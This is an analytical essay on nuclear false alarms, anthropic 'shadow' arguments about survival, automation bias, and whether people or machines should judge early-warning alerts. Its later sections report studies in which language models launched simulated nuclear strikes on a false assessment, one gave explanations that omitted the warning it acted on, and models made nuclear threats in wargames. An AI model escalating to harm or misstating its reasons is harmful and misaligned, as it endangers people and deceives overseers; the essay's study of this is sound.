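Conditioning on survival is sometimes correct. In an example from Thomas, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Believers in the anthropic shadow treat humanity like the centenarians, but Thomas thinks humanity may be more like the people picked in their youth.

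Thomas's comparison fits nuclear war especially well because billions of people were alive before the alarms went off. A woman born in 1940 could have predicted in 1960 that, if nuclear war was very likely, she would probably be dead by 1990. If she was still alive in 1990, she had some evidence that nuclear war had not been very likely. It would be odd if her grandson, who has read the same history, could not draw the same conclusion just because he was born later.

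Thomas finds the same mistake in two other papers. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural extinction risk from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. They worried that any humans able to study their past would find a long record of survival, however high the risk had been. Thomas replies that the survival of humans for long enough to become observers is itself evidence of low risk. Including that evidence restores the naive result, in which 200,000 years of survival favour an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a million to one.

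In the other paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom look for a limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters that no selection effect can bias. They use the fact that Earth formed late in the history of the universe, which would be surprising if such disasters were common. They conclude, at 95% confidence, that the average interval between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a stricter limit, 4.5 billion years, by counting the time without a disaster.

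### Other worlds and strong priors

In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed defends the opposite conclusion with a parallel from the philosophy of religion. Some people argue that a universe so well suited to life must have a designer. A common objection is that there may be many universes, and observers could only find themselves in one that allows life. Reed argues that if this objection works, a similar one works for nuclear war. There may be many worlds, most of them destroyed, and survivors would still find themselves in one that escaped. The fact that our world has avoided nuclear war would then not show that the risk was low.

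The woman born in 1940 is a problem for the parallel because she could make her prediction before the danger had passed, whereas nobody would ever have existed to make one in a universe with the wrong physical constants. The existence of other worlds does not change what she should conclude. If there are 1,000 worlds like hers, at least one will almost certainly survive whether the risk of war is 10% or 90%, so the survival of some world is no evidence about the risk. But she knows that her own world survived, which is nine times as likely at the lower risk.

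Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal may come from strong prior beliefs. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who takes up juggling chainsaws and, after a few months without an accident, declares it safe. Dynomight thinks people who object that a dead juggler could not have said so are really expressing two other beliefs: that there are very good reasons to think the hobby dangerous, and that a few months without an accident are not enough to outweigh them. The same reasoning applies to estimates of nuclear risk, with no adjustment for the possibility of not existing. In Dynomight's example, someone almost certain in 1962 that the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year should lower that estimate only to 0.986% after 62 years without nuclear war, while someone much less sure should lower it to about 0.64%.

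Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that anthropic reasoning applies to anything subject to uncertain selection, not only to observers, and that treating it as special bypasses established statistical methods. On this view, a planet that escaped a war poses the same kind of problem as a fish that escaped a net, and an analyst should ask how each came to be in the sample.

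Some researchers still defend the idea of an anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that some catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. An earlier objection was that observers are unlikely to find themselves in a world with a strong shadow. Turchin responds by suggesting that all habitable planets share some baseline level of danger. That may justify a higher initial estimate of the risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring survival afterwards. Turchin includes nuclear war among the affected catastrophes, though the analogy fits it poorly. Tensions and arsenals have both risen and fallen since 1945, and there is no obvious reason why a false alarm should become more dangerous the longer peace lasts.

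### Ten alarms

The choice of method makes a large difference to the argument from Petrov. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms, and that people catch each one with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.8, independently of the others. Suppose also that every alarm they miss leads to nuclear war, and that the two hypotheses are equally probable before we look at what happened.

The chance of getting through all ten alarms is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if people are reliable, and 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, if they are not. Someone who takes survival at face value would raise the probability that people are reliable from the prior of 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.904)/(0.5 × 0.904 + 0.5 × 0.107), or 0.89.

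Someone who thinks survival is not evidence gives survival a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, because only survivors can ask the question. The probability of each hypothesis then stays at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

In an intermediate case, 30% of observers would survive a war. Of 1,000 equally populated worlds with reliable people, about 904 avoid war, and the other 96 together have as many survivors as 29 intact worlds. So 904/933, or 97%, of the remaining observers have no war in their past. Of 1,000 such worlds with unreliable people, 107 avoid war and the other 893 have as many survivors as 268 intact worlds, so only 107/375, or 29%, of the remaining observers have no war in their past. Someone who takes being an observer as given, and then notices that there has been no war, should put the probability of reliable people at 0.97/(0.97 + 0.29), or 0.77.

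| Share of observers who would survive a war | Probability that people are reliable, taking being an observer as given |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.89 |

Thomas's approach gives 0.89 in every row, because once we know there was no war, the number of people who would have survived one doesn't affect the answer.

A practical choice helps to decide between 0.89 and 0.5 as the probability that the crews are reliable. After the ten alarms, a government can keep its warning crews or replace them with new ones, who are as likely to be reliable as the old crews originally were. Among 1,000 worlds with reliable crews and 1,000 with unreliable ones, about 1,011 survive the first ten alarms, and 904 of those have reliable crews. Surviving worlds that keep their crews have an 82% chance of getting through ten more alarms, compared with 51% for those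 that replace them. A method that treats survival as no evidence is a poor guide to action, because it gives the government no reason to prefer keeping its crews.

The one defense of 0.5 against this assumes that reliability is a fact about human nature that is the same in every world, so there is no mixture of good and bad crews to choose from. It also assumes that there are a great many such worlds, that a war leaves no survivors, and that a person should reason like a random draw from all observers who live after the alarms. All of those observers have a peaceful past under either hypothesis, so the peace gives them no evidence for one over the other, and the answer is 0.5.

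The result depends on who is in the draw. If it also includes everyone who lived before the alarms, and the two periods have equal populations, the answer rises to 0.83, because a person is more likely to live after the alarms if more worlds survive them. Under some theories of anthropic reasoning, a hypothesis is also more likely the more observers it implies, which brings the answer back to 0.89. Nobody has a convincing rule for choosing the group, so a conclusion that holds only for one particular group is weak.

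After Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers debated cases with many planets. In one exchange about two planets, a Stanford researcher who posts as trammell accepted the example's result but denied that "anthropic shadow" described it correctly.

Even a probability of 0.89 gives the argument from Petrov limited support, because survival cannot show who or what stopped the alarms. A third hypothesis is that officers catch only half of all false alarms but launch procedures stop 98% of the rest. The whole system then stops 99%, the same as with reliable officers. If all three hypotheses start at one third, ten false alarms without a war raise reliable officers and reliable procedures to 0.47 each and lower the unreliable system to 0.06. The absence of war is good evidence that some safeguard works, but it does not change the odds between officers and procedures.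 Telling them apart requires evidence about where alarms stopped, such as how the thirty Soviet command centres responded to the mistaken alert order.

### Would a nuclear war leave nobody to ask?

Few estimates support the extreme version of the shadow, which assumes that a nuclear war would kill every observer. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide for people choosing careers, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 20–50%. It reports estimates from 0.005% to 1% for the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Dividing the highest estimate of catastrophe by the lowest estimate of war gives a 5% chance that a war would cause such a catastrophe. Dividing the lowest estimate of catastrophe by the highest estimate of war gives 0.01%. Both figures are rough because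 they combine different people's guesses, but they suggest that a nuclear war would leave survivors at least 95% of the time.

If all that matters is whether anyone survives, Q in Ćirković and colleagues' model, the probability of surviving a war, is at least 0.95. With Q at 0.95 and P, the probability of a war, at 0.5, 49% of inhabited planets would have a war in their past (0.475/0.975). That differs from the true risk of 50% by less than 3%, compared with a factor of 5.5 in the volcano example.

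The effect could be larger if the number of observers matters. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons*, researchers now believe that the worst consequence of a nuclear war would be nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and causes worldwide famine. A war that killed 70% of humanity would produce the 0.77 in the table. But that is still well above 0.5, and the survivors would know there had been a war.

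Turchin restricts the relevant observers further, to "qualified" ones, who appeared only about 50 years ago. A defender of the anthropic shadow might say that these are the people who think about anthropic reasoning, and that a nuclear war would kill most of them by destroying universities. If only 1% of them survived, the probability that people were reliable would fall to 0.52. But it is hard to take seriously that the lesson of the Cold War depends on how many of these people would have survived a war, since a surviving farmer in Argentina would also have excellent evidence that someone had failed to prevent it.

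For nuclear war, ordinary survivorship bias is probably the more serious of the two problems. It would arise if a war destroyed the places where officers work and governments keep records, even if humanity survived.

### Near-misses and smaller wars as a check

Anyone still worried about the shadow can test for it, because it hides only events that leave no observers. If the world survived great danger by luck, signs of that danger should appear in events that stopped short of catastrophe. Turchin suggests estimating the strength of the shadow from the frequency of near-misses. A related check is to look for smaller nuclear wars, which would have left survivors to record them.

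Even if a war started by a false alarm would kill everyone, survivors can learn a good deal about how dangerous their world is by finding out how far their past alarms went. In the earlier example, the fragile system has five checks that each stop half of false alarms, and the robust system has five that each stop 90%. Among worlds where people have survived ten alarms, the chance that at least one alarm reached the fourth or fifth check is 64% with the fragile system and about 1% with the robust one. These figures already condition on survival, so even someone who insists on doing that can use them.

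The American record looks fairly reassuring on this test. None of the alarms from January 1979 to June 1980 reached the conference that includes the president, and Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet General Staff considered acting on Petrov's alarm. If ten alarms had all stopped before the last two checks, that would favour the robust system by nearly 3 to 1. The evidence is weaker for periods of crisis, from which we know of fewer incidents, and for submarine B-59, which had hardly any checks.

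The absence of smaller nuclear wars is also evidence about the risk, but its strength depends on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. Suppose the risk were high enough that we would expect two nuclear wars by now, occurring at random. If a quarter of such wars would kill everyone, survivors should expect to have seen 1.5 of the others, and would have only a 22% chance of having seen none. If nine in ten would kill everyone, survivors would have an 82% chance of having seen none, so the absence of war would be only weak evidence of a low risk. The estimates that 80,000 Hours reports imply that nearly all nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is real evidence against a very high risk.

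This check fails for hazards that give no partial warnings. Ćirković and colleagues discuss a collapse of the quantum vacuum, which would destroy Earth without any smaller versions happening first. A mistaken nuclear alarm, by contrast, has to pass through people and equipment that leave traces, although secrecy can hide those traces for decades.

Near-misses can also lead people to the opposite conclusion. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an online version of Reed's argument, uses the known close calls to argue that conventional explanations of humanity's survival are inadequate. How surprising survival is depends on the probability assigned to each close call. If each of the 13 episodes that Lewis and colleagues describe had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was only 2.4%. At 5% each, it was 51%, and survival needs no special explanation. The 25% would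 be a guess, and historians dispute how close several of the episodes came to nuclear war, so it makes more sense to lower the guess than to infer that most worlds like this one have perished.

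## Whether a machine would have done worse

The night of Petrov's alarm shows only that he did better than one Soviet computer with a fault in its software. People use premise 5 to argue about other machines, so they also need to know how a better program would have handled his alarm, and how people and programs would each handle a real attack.

The machine in this comparison should be one that a government would buy, which may not be the best one available. Planners conceived NORAD's computer system in 1968, but it did not come into use until 1979. Hart and Goldwater blamed such delays on purchasing rules that also covered payroll computers, and wrote that most equipment of this kind was obsolete before anyone used it.

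### Petrov's reasons as software

Petrov's main reasons for judging the alarm false were a rule (a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles), a prior belief (a surprise attack was unlikely) and distrust of a new system. Engineers could program all three into a machine, though some more easily than others.

A program could apply Petrov's rule in one line of code, marking any reported attack of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful. It would do so every time, even in a crisis. But an enemy who learned of the rule could attack with 49 missiles. The rule also wouldn't catch false alarms that report large attacks. On 3 June 1980, an American display went from 2 missiles to 200 in eighteen seconds, so an officer who relied on the rule would have believed the attack was real once the count reached 200.

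A program could also use Bayes' theorem to combine the rule with the prior belief. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and detects 99% of real attacks, and that five missiles or fewer appear in half of false alarms but in only one real attack in 20. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, a five-missile alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If war seems close enough to raise the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 50% chance of being real, which is the figure Petrov remembered. Software would do this arithmetic better than a frightened officer, but somebody has to supply the chance of an attack, and in September 1983 that person might have shared Andropov's fear of an American first strike.

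Programming a system to distrust its own warnings is harder. It can keep a record of its errors, but a new system has almost no record. Petrov had better grounds for distrust because he spent his working days adjusting the software. An engineer could write a second program to check the first, as long as the two did not share mistaken assumptions.

Besides adding a second viewing angle, Soviet engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections, and by 2000 they had more than 15 years of data on natural events that could fool the sensors, according to Forden and colleagues. The system could then tell sunlight from a missile using the second angle, which Petrov did not have, so he had to guess from the circumstances. A machine can therefore do better than Petrov on the alarm he faced, but only because engineers learned of the fault from an alarm that a person had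 to judge.

The argument for keeping a person in the warning system is strongest when a fault appears for the first time. It is weaker for faults that engineers already understand, although their first fix doesn't always work, as NORAD found in June 1980.

### A device that always answers "false alarm"

A machine that answered "false alarm" to every report of an attack would have matched Petrov in 1983. It would have been right about all 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated between January 1979 and June 1980. It would also have done better than the thirty Soviet command centres as a group, because one of them obeyed the mistaken alert order they all received.

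Nobody would install such a box, because it would also dismiss a real attack. But no state with an early-warning system has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so the historical record cannot show that officers are any better than the box at recognising one. On this evidence, the share of real attacks that officers would recognise in time could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The sensors are easier to assess than the people. Warning satellites see real rocket launches almost every day, so engineers can measure how many they miss. Nobody can run a similar test of whether officers and leaders would accept, in the few minutes available, that an attack was real. If the attack reported in 1983 had been real, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss it.

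A test from another field shows why both kinds of error matter. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) used replayed real American weather alerts to test an assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. With a neutral prompt and no access to the alerts, the assistant wrongly suggested that conditions were calm in 26 of 69 cases with an active warning. When it could see the alerts, it never made that error, but it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases with no warning. A more carefully written prompt eliminated both errors in the test.

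Someone who looked only at the dangerous days would have rated the last two versions as equally good. The nuclear record has the opposite gap because it contains only calm days.

### The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980

In 1980 NORAD tested its lines to the other American command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so NORAD could not see the false numbers it was sending to the other posts.

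The fault first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, while the one at the backup command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. NORAD started a technical investigation, but nobody put any forces on alert.

It returned on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. The sequence below combines *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), which is Harold Brown's memorandum to Carter, with *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper.

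| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| About 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
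| About 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| About 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

During the first conference, the Pentagon's display also showed 220 land-based missiles, all marked as already landed, but nobody had felt anything.

The officers had good evidence that the alarm was false. Their boards showed the computer's output alongside the readings from the satellites and radars, which were clear throughout. Brown told Carter that the officers had therefore known from the beginning that it was probably a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and that different command posts were seeing different numbers.

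Over the next three days, NORAD installed software to catch the error. It also restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the new software failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the backup centre's 2,020. The bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started their engines. The Pentagon called a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. Strategic Air Command still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

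Hart and Goldwater judged that the system as a whole had worked, because its human part "correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape a real attack and starting their engines does not launch them.

Podvig draws a nearly opposite lesson, that a human in the loop guarantees nothing. The officers could see that the sensors were clear, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He finds no good reason for them to have called the conferences at all, or to have taken so long to end the alarm of 3 June. He thinks they were following checklists that had no entry for a machine whose output was plainly nonsense, and that they did not feel free to add one.

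The senators are right that nobody came close to launching anything. Podvig has the better case about what the officers did in the meantime, especially on 6 June, when the crews ran to their aircraft even though NORAD was trying to reproduce a known fault. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so the officer was doing what a very simple machine would have done.

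After June, the command began waiting, under most conditions, for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for the sensors' own data to support it. A program could have compared the warning with that data in a fraction of a second.

But the senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause a real one to be ignored. Podvig has to address these concerns, because an officer who ended every strange alarm within seconds would satisfy him but be easier for an enemy to fool.

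The June alarms were also unusually easy to recognise as false. A sophisticated AI system might produce a false alarm that followed the expected pattern of an attack and looked the same at every command post. If the system also combined the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might no longer see the separate readings that showed the 1980 alarms were false.

### How far people follow a machine

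A person who checks a machine's output adds little if they usually accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

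People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after seeing its advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

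| Share of trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares include trials with right and wrong advice together, which makes the first row look low. When the advice was wrong, a statistical model put the chance of following it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though they were also much better at the task in practice rounds. (The model adjusts for this.)

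Neither group was much inclined to believe the AI, so participants more often erred by ignoring good advice. In a warning centre, that could mean dismissing a real attack. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have felt sure of their first answer. Kania uses the USS Vincennes as an example of too much trust in a machine, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of too little, because the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian.

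Medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If watch officers behaved like the very experienced radiologists, they would catch slightly fewer than half of the machine's errors.

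Following a machine can still be worthwhile if it is usually right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 74% of the time for its feedback to do more harm than good. For students, whom wrong feedback hurt more, the threshold is about 58%. These averages are less reassuring for nuclear warning, where a single mistake could outweigh any number of correct answers.

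The evidence on experts is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks like their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. The radiologists are an exception, since they showed the bias on the kind of image they read every day.

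The design of a warning system may encourage the bias. Michael Horowitz and two co-authors point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the siren and red screen in Petrov's bunker, meant to get the officer's attention, could also make a false alarm more convincing.

### Experiments with a Petrov-type alarm

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, comes closest to testing people and machines on Petrov's problem. In the experiment, 113 people read descriptions of five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and decided after each whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but participants with AI support also saw an assessment that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

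| | No AI advice | AI had seemed reliable | AI had already failed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who launched | 8.8% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-3.5 runs that launched | 0% | 90% | Not reported |
| GPT-4 runs that launched | 0% | 40% | Not reported |

The groups were small. The percentages for people correspond to about 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, and each model had ten runs in each condition. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same advice from a human analyst, so the study can't rule out that some participants would have followed any confident adviser.

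Even so, the experiment suggests that a language model is a poor replacement for Petrov if its job is to check another machine. Both models launched when given the false assessment, and GPT-3.5 did so much more often than people did. Without the assessment, neither model launched, while a few people did. But a model that launches 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never launching in only ten runs. Both models are also several years old, so their launch rates are weak evidence about current models.

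The result for people who had seen the AI fail is more useful. Petrov resembled them, since he knew his system's weaknesses from long experience. His distrust would have been harder to maintain after ten years without an error. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with systems that are always highly accurate. Tao's recommendation to train operators with simulated failures seems sensible, but the experiment's final scenario contained only a false warning, so it cannot show whether this training would also make people ignore a true one.

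Tests of newer models mostly measure something different, which is how far a model would escalate a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though most threatened to use them much more often.

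Kenneth Payne of King's College London got a very different result when he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out simulated crises. The models made nuclear threats in 95% of the crises, according to the university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne adds that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games.

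The results do not contradict each other, because one test was a single question with a fixed set of answers and the other was a long contest between two opponents. But the conclusion depends on the test, so it would be misleading to quote only one result as the nuclear behaviour of AI. Neither study measured whether a model would believe a false alarm, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. They do cite a US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

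Jensen and colleagues' findings on consistency are more relevant to a watch officer's job. They asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A warning centre could hardly use a system whose judgment of an alarm might change if someone asked again. Consistency alone is not enough, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

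A machine doing Petrov's job would not have to be a language model. Messmer distinguishes neural networks from rules-based programs, which always give the same answer to the same data. A program that checked the display against the sensor data would have done well in June 1980, without having to make any political judgment.

None of these experiments was a fair test, which would give trained crews and candidate programs the same simulated alarms, with realistic sensor data and an unpredictable mix of real and false attacks.

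### The choice as an inequality

The choice between a person and a machine comes down to two kinds of extra error. People should keep the post if

N × (pₘ − pₕ) × F > A × (sₕ − sₘ) × D.

The left side is the expected yearly loss from the extra false launches that a machine would cause. N is the number of false alarms that reach the post each year, pₘ and pₕ are the chances that a false alarm leads to a launch when a machine or a human is at the post, and F is the loss from such a launch. The right side is the expected yearly loss from the extra real attacks that a human would miss. A is the yearly chance of a real attack, sₕ and sₘ are the chances that a human or a machine misses it, and D is the additional loss from failing to recognise it in time.

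| Term | What near-misses show about it |
|---|---|
| N, false alarms a year | A rough minimum, because many went unrecorded |
| pₕ, launch on a false alarm with a person | Probably low in calm times, uncertain in a crisis |
| pₘ, the same with a machine | Very little, because people have always checked the machines |
| A, chance of a real attack | Almost nothing |
| sₕ and sₘ, missed attacks | Nothing, because every alarm was false |
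| F and D, the losses | Nothing, because they depend on arsenals and launch plans |

If the machine would cause fewer false launches and also miss fewer attacks, it is better than people, however large the losses from each kind of error. If it would do worse on both, people are better. The losses affect the comparison only when one would cause fewer false launches and the other would miss fewer attacks.

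In another made-up example, one false alarm a year reaches the post, and having a machine there instead of a person raises the chance that it leads to a launch by 1 in 10,000. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the share of attacks missed is 10 percentage points higher with people than with the machine. Using the machine would then add one false launch and prevent one missed attack every 10,000 years, on average.

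A false launch is worse than a missed warning because it starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A missed warning worsens a war that the enemy has already started. A warning does not stop the missiles, but it lets leaders move to safety, bombers take off and, under launch on warning, missiles leave their silos before the enemy destroys them. If D is a tenth of F, the inequality favours people by 10 to 1.

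D is lower still if a state plans to ride out an attack and retaliate with weapons that can survive it, because the state then loses less by recognising the attack late. Waiting for explosions also makes a launch on a false alarm far less likely, whoever is on watch. Suppose D falls to a hundredth of F. That change alone would make the case for people ten times stronger. But if waiting also cuts the risk of a false-alarm launch by a factor of 500, the left side falls to F/5,000,000 and the right side to F/1,000,000. The comparison then favours the machine by 5 to 1, but the amount at stake has fallen by a factor of about 100, so it matters much less who holds the post.

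A government can also use both an officer and a machine. If an alarm is passed on only when both judge it real, the pair will pass on fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. If the officer misses 10% of real attacks and the machine independently misses 1%, the pair would miss 10.9%. If either could pass on an alarm alone, they would miss only 0.1%, but they would also pass on every false alarm that fooled either of them. Requiring agreement makes sense if false launches are the main worry, which they should be if D is much smaller than F.

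### The case for automated response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, think missed or late warnings are the greater danger. They argue that Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and they quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response and direct it.

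Their argument is better than the paper's title suggests. A president woken with six minutes left to decide will probably not exercise much judgment, and might do better to think the decision through beforehand. In terms of the inequality, they believe sₕ is rising because people cannot keep up. They also think automation could lower A, since an enemy who is certain of retaliation has less reason to attack.

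In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help it. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones, and there was some evidence, though inconsistent, that automation made these threats even more credible or more effective.

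But in that scenario the credible threat helps an aggressor. Automated threats also made the public see the threatening country as more dangerous and favour more military spending. Because such systems could raise the risk of nuclear use, Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend them.

Lowther and McGiffin mention the alternative of building forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate later. They object that this means accepting many American deaths and the possible loss of the country's leadership. But an automated response fires back instead of stopping the incoming missiles, so it would prevent those deaths only if it deterred the attack. Lowther and McGiffin also admit that AI has failed many times and that a learning system has no nuclear wars to learn from.

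Their proposal would combine detection and response in one system. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping them apart, so that whoever decides whether the country is under attack does not also decide how to respond. In June 1980 that separation gave other people time to find out that the display was wrong. With automatic response, a convincing false alarm could lead directly to a launch. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the proposal within a month of its publication.

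### Accountability and unforeseen situations

Defenders of human control can accept that a machine might make fewer errors on average. They worry most about situations its designers did not foresee, such as a display showing that 220 missiles have landed even though nobody has heard an explosion. Tests cannot settle how a program would handle such cases, because anyone who writes a test for a situation has already foreseen it.

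People can also refuse to obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents Petrov's decision as disobedience in a system that favours protocol, and asks whether military AI could permit anything like it. Petrov may have broken no rule, since judging alarms was probably part of his job, but the question is still a good one. An engineer could program a machine to reject some orders, but someone would have to specify in advance which ones. A person who can refuse a mistaken order can also refuse a correct one, and a government that relies on deterrence will not want its officers to refuse correct orders often.

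The argument from accountability is that someone should have to answer for a decision that could kill millions of people, whatever the error rates. An investigator can question an officer, and a government can retrain or dismiss one. A language model's explanations may be less useful to an investigator. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5 launched nine times after the AI's false warning, and in five of those cases its explanation omitted the warning and described the other data as dangerous instead. Petrov's explanations also changed over the years, but his superiors could question him the next morning.

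Accountability is worth little, however, if the accountable person has no real chance to disagree. An officer who has two minutes to approve an assessment and cannot see the data behind it serves mainly as someone to blame. A government that keeps people in the chain for accountability has to give them time and independent access to the sensor data.

### Putting time and launch plans first

Some specialists would rather change the conditions under which anyone has to judge an alarm. Andreasen, like Lowther and McGiffin, worries about faster weapons and leaders with only minutes to decide, but his *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) recommends stronger safeguards in every nuclear-armed state instead of a faster response. Podvig likewise puts the design of the command system first. He argues that in June 1980 the officers' procedures and judgment both reflected the assumption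 that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

AI could help with this approach if it gave leaders more time to think, as Messmer hopes. Faster analysis won't give them that time if the armed forces use the minutes saved to shorten the whole procedure.

The inequality supports this third group more clearly than the other two. Waiting for explosions lowers the risk from a false alarm whether pₘ or pₕ is larger, and nobody knows which is. Survivable forces also reduce the loss from a missed attack. The approach is weakest in a crisis, when leaders who expect a strike on their own bunker may abandon a plan to wait. They would then be relying on the person or machine reporting the alarm.
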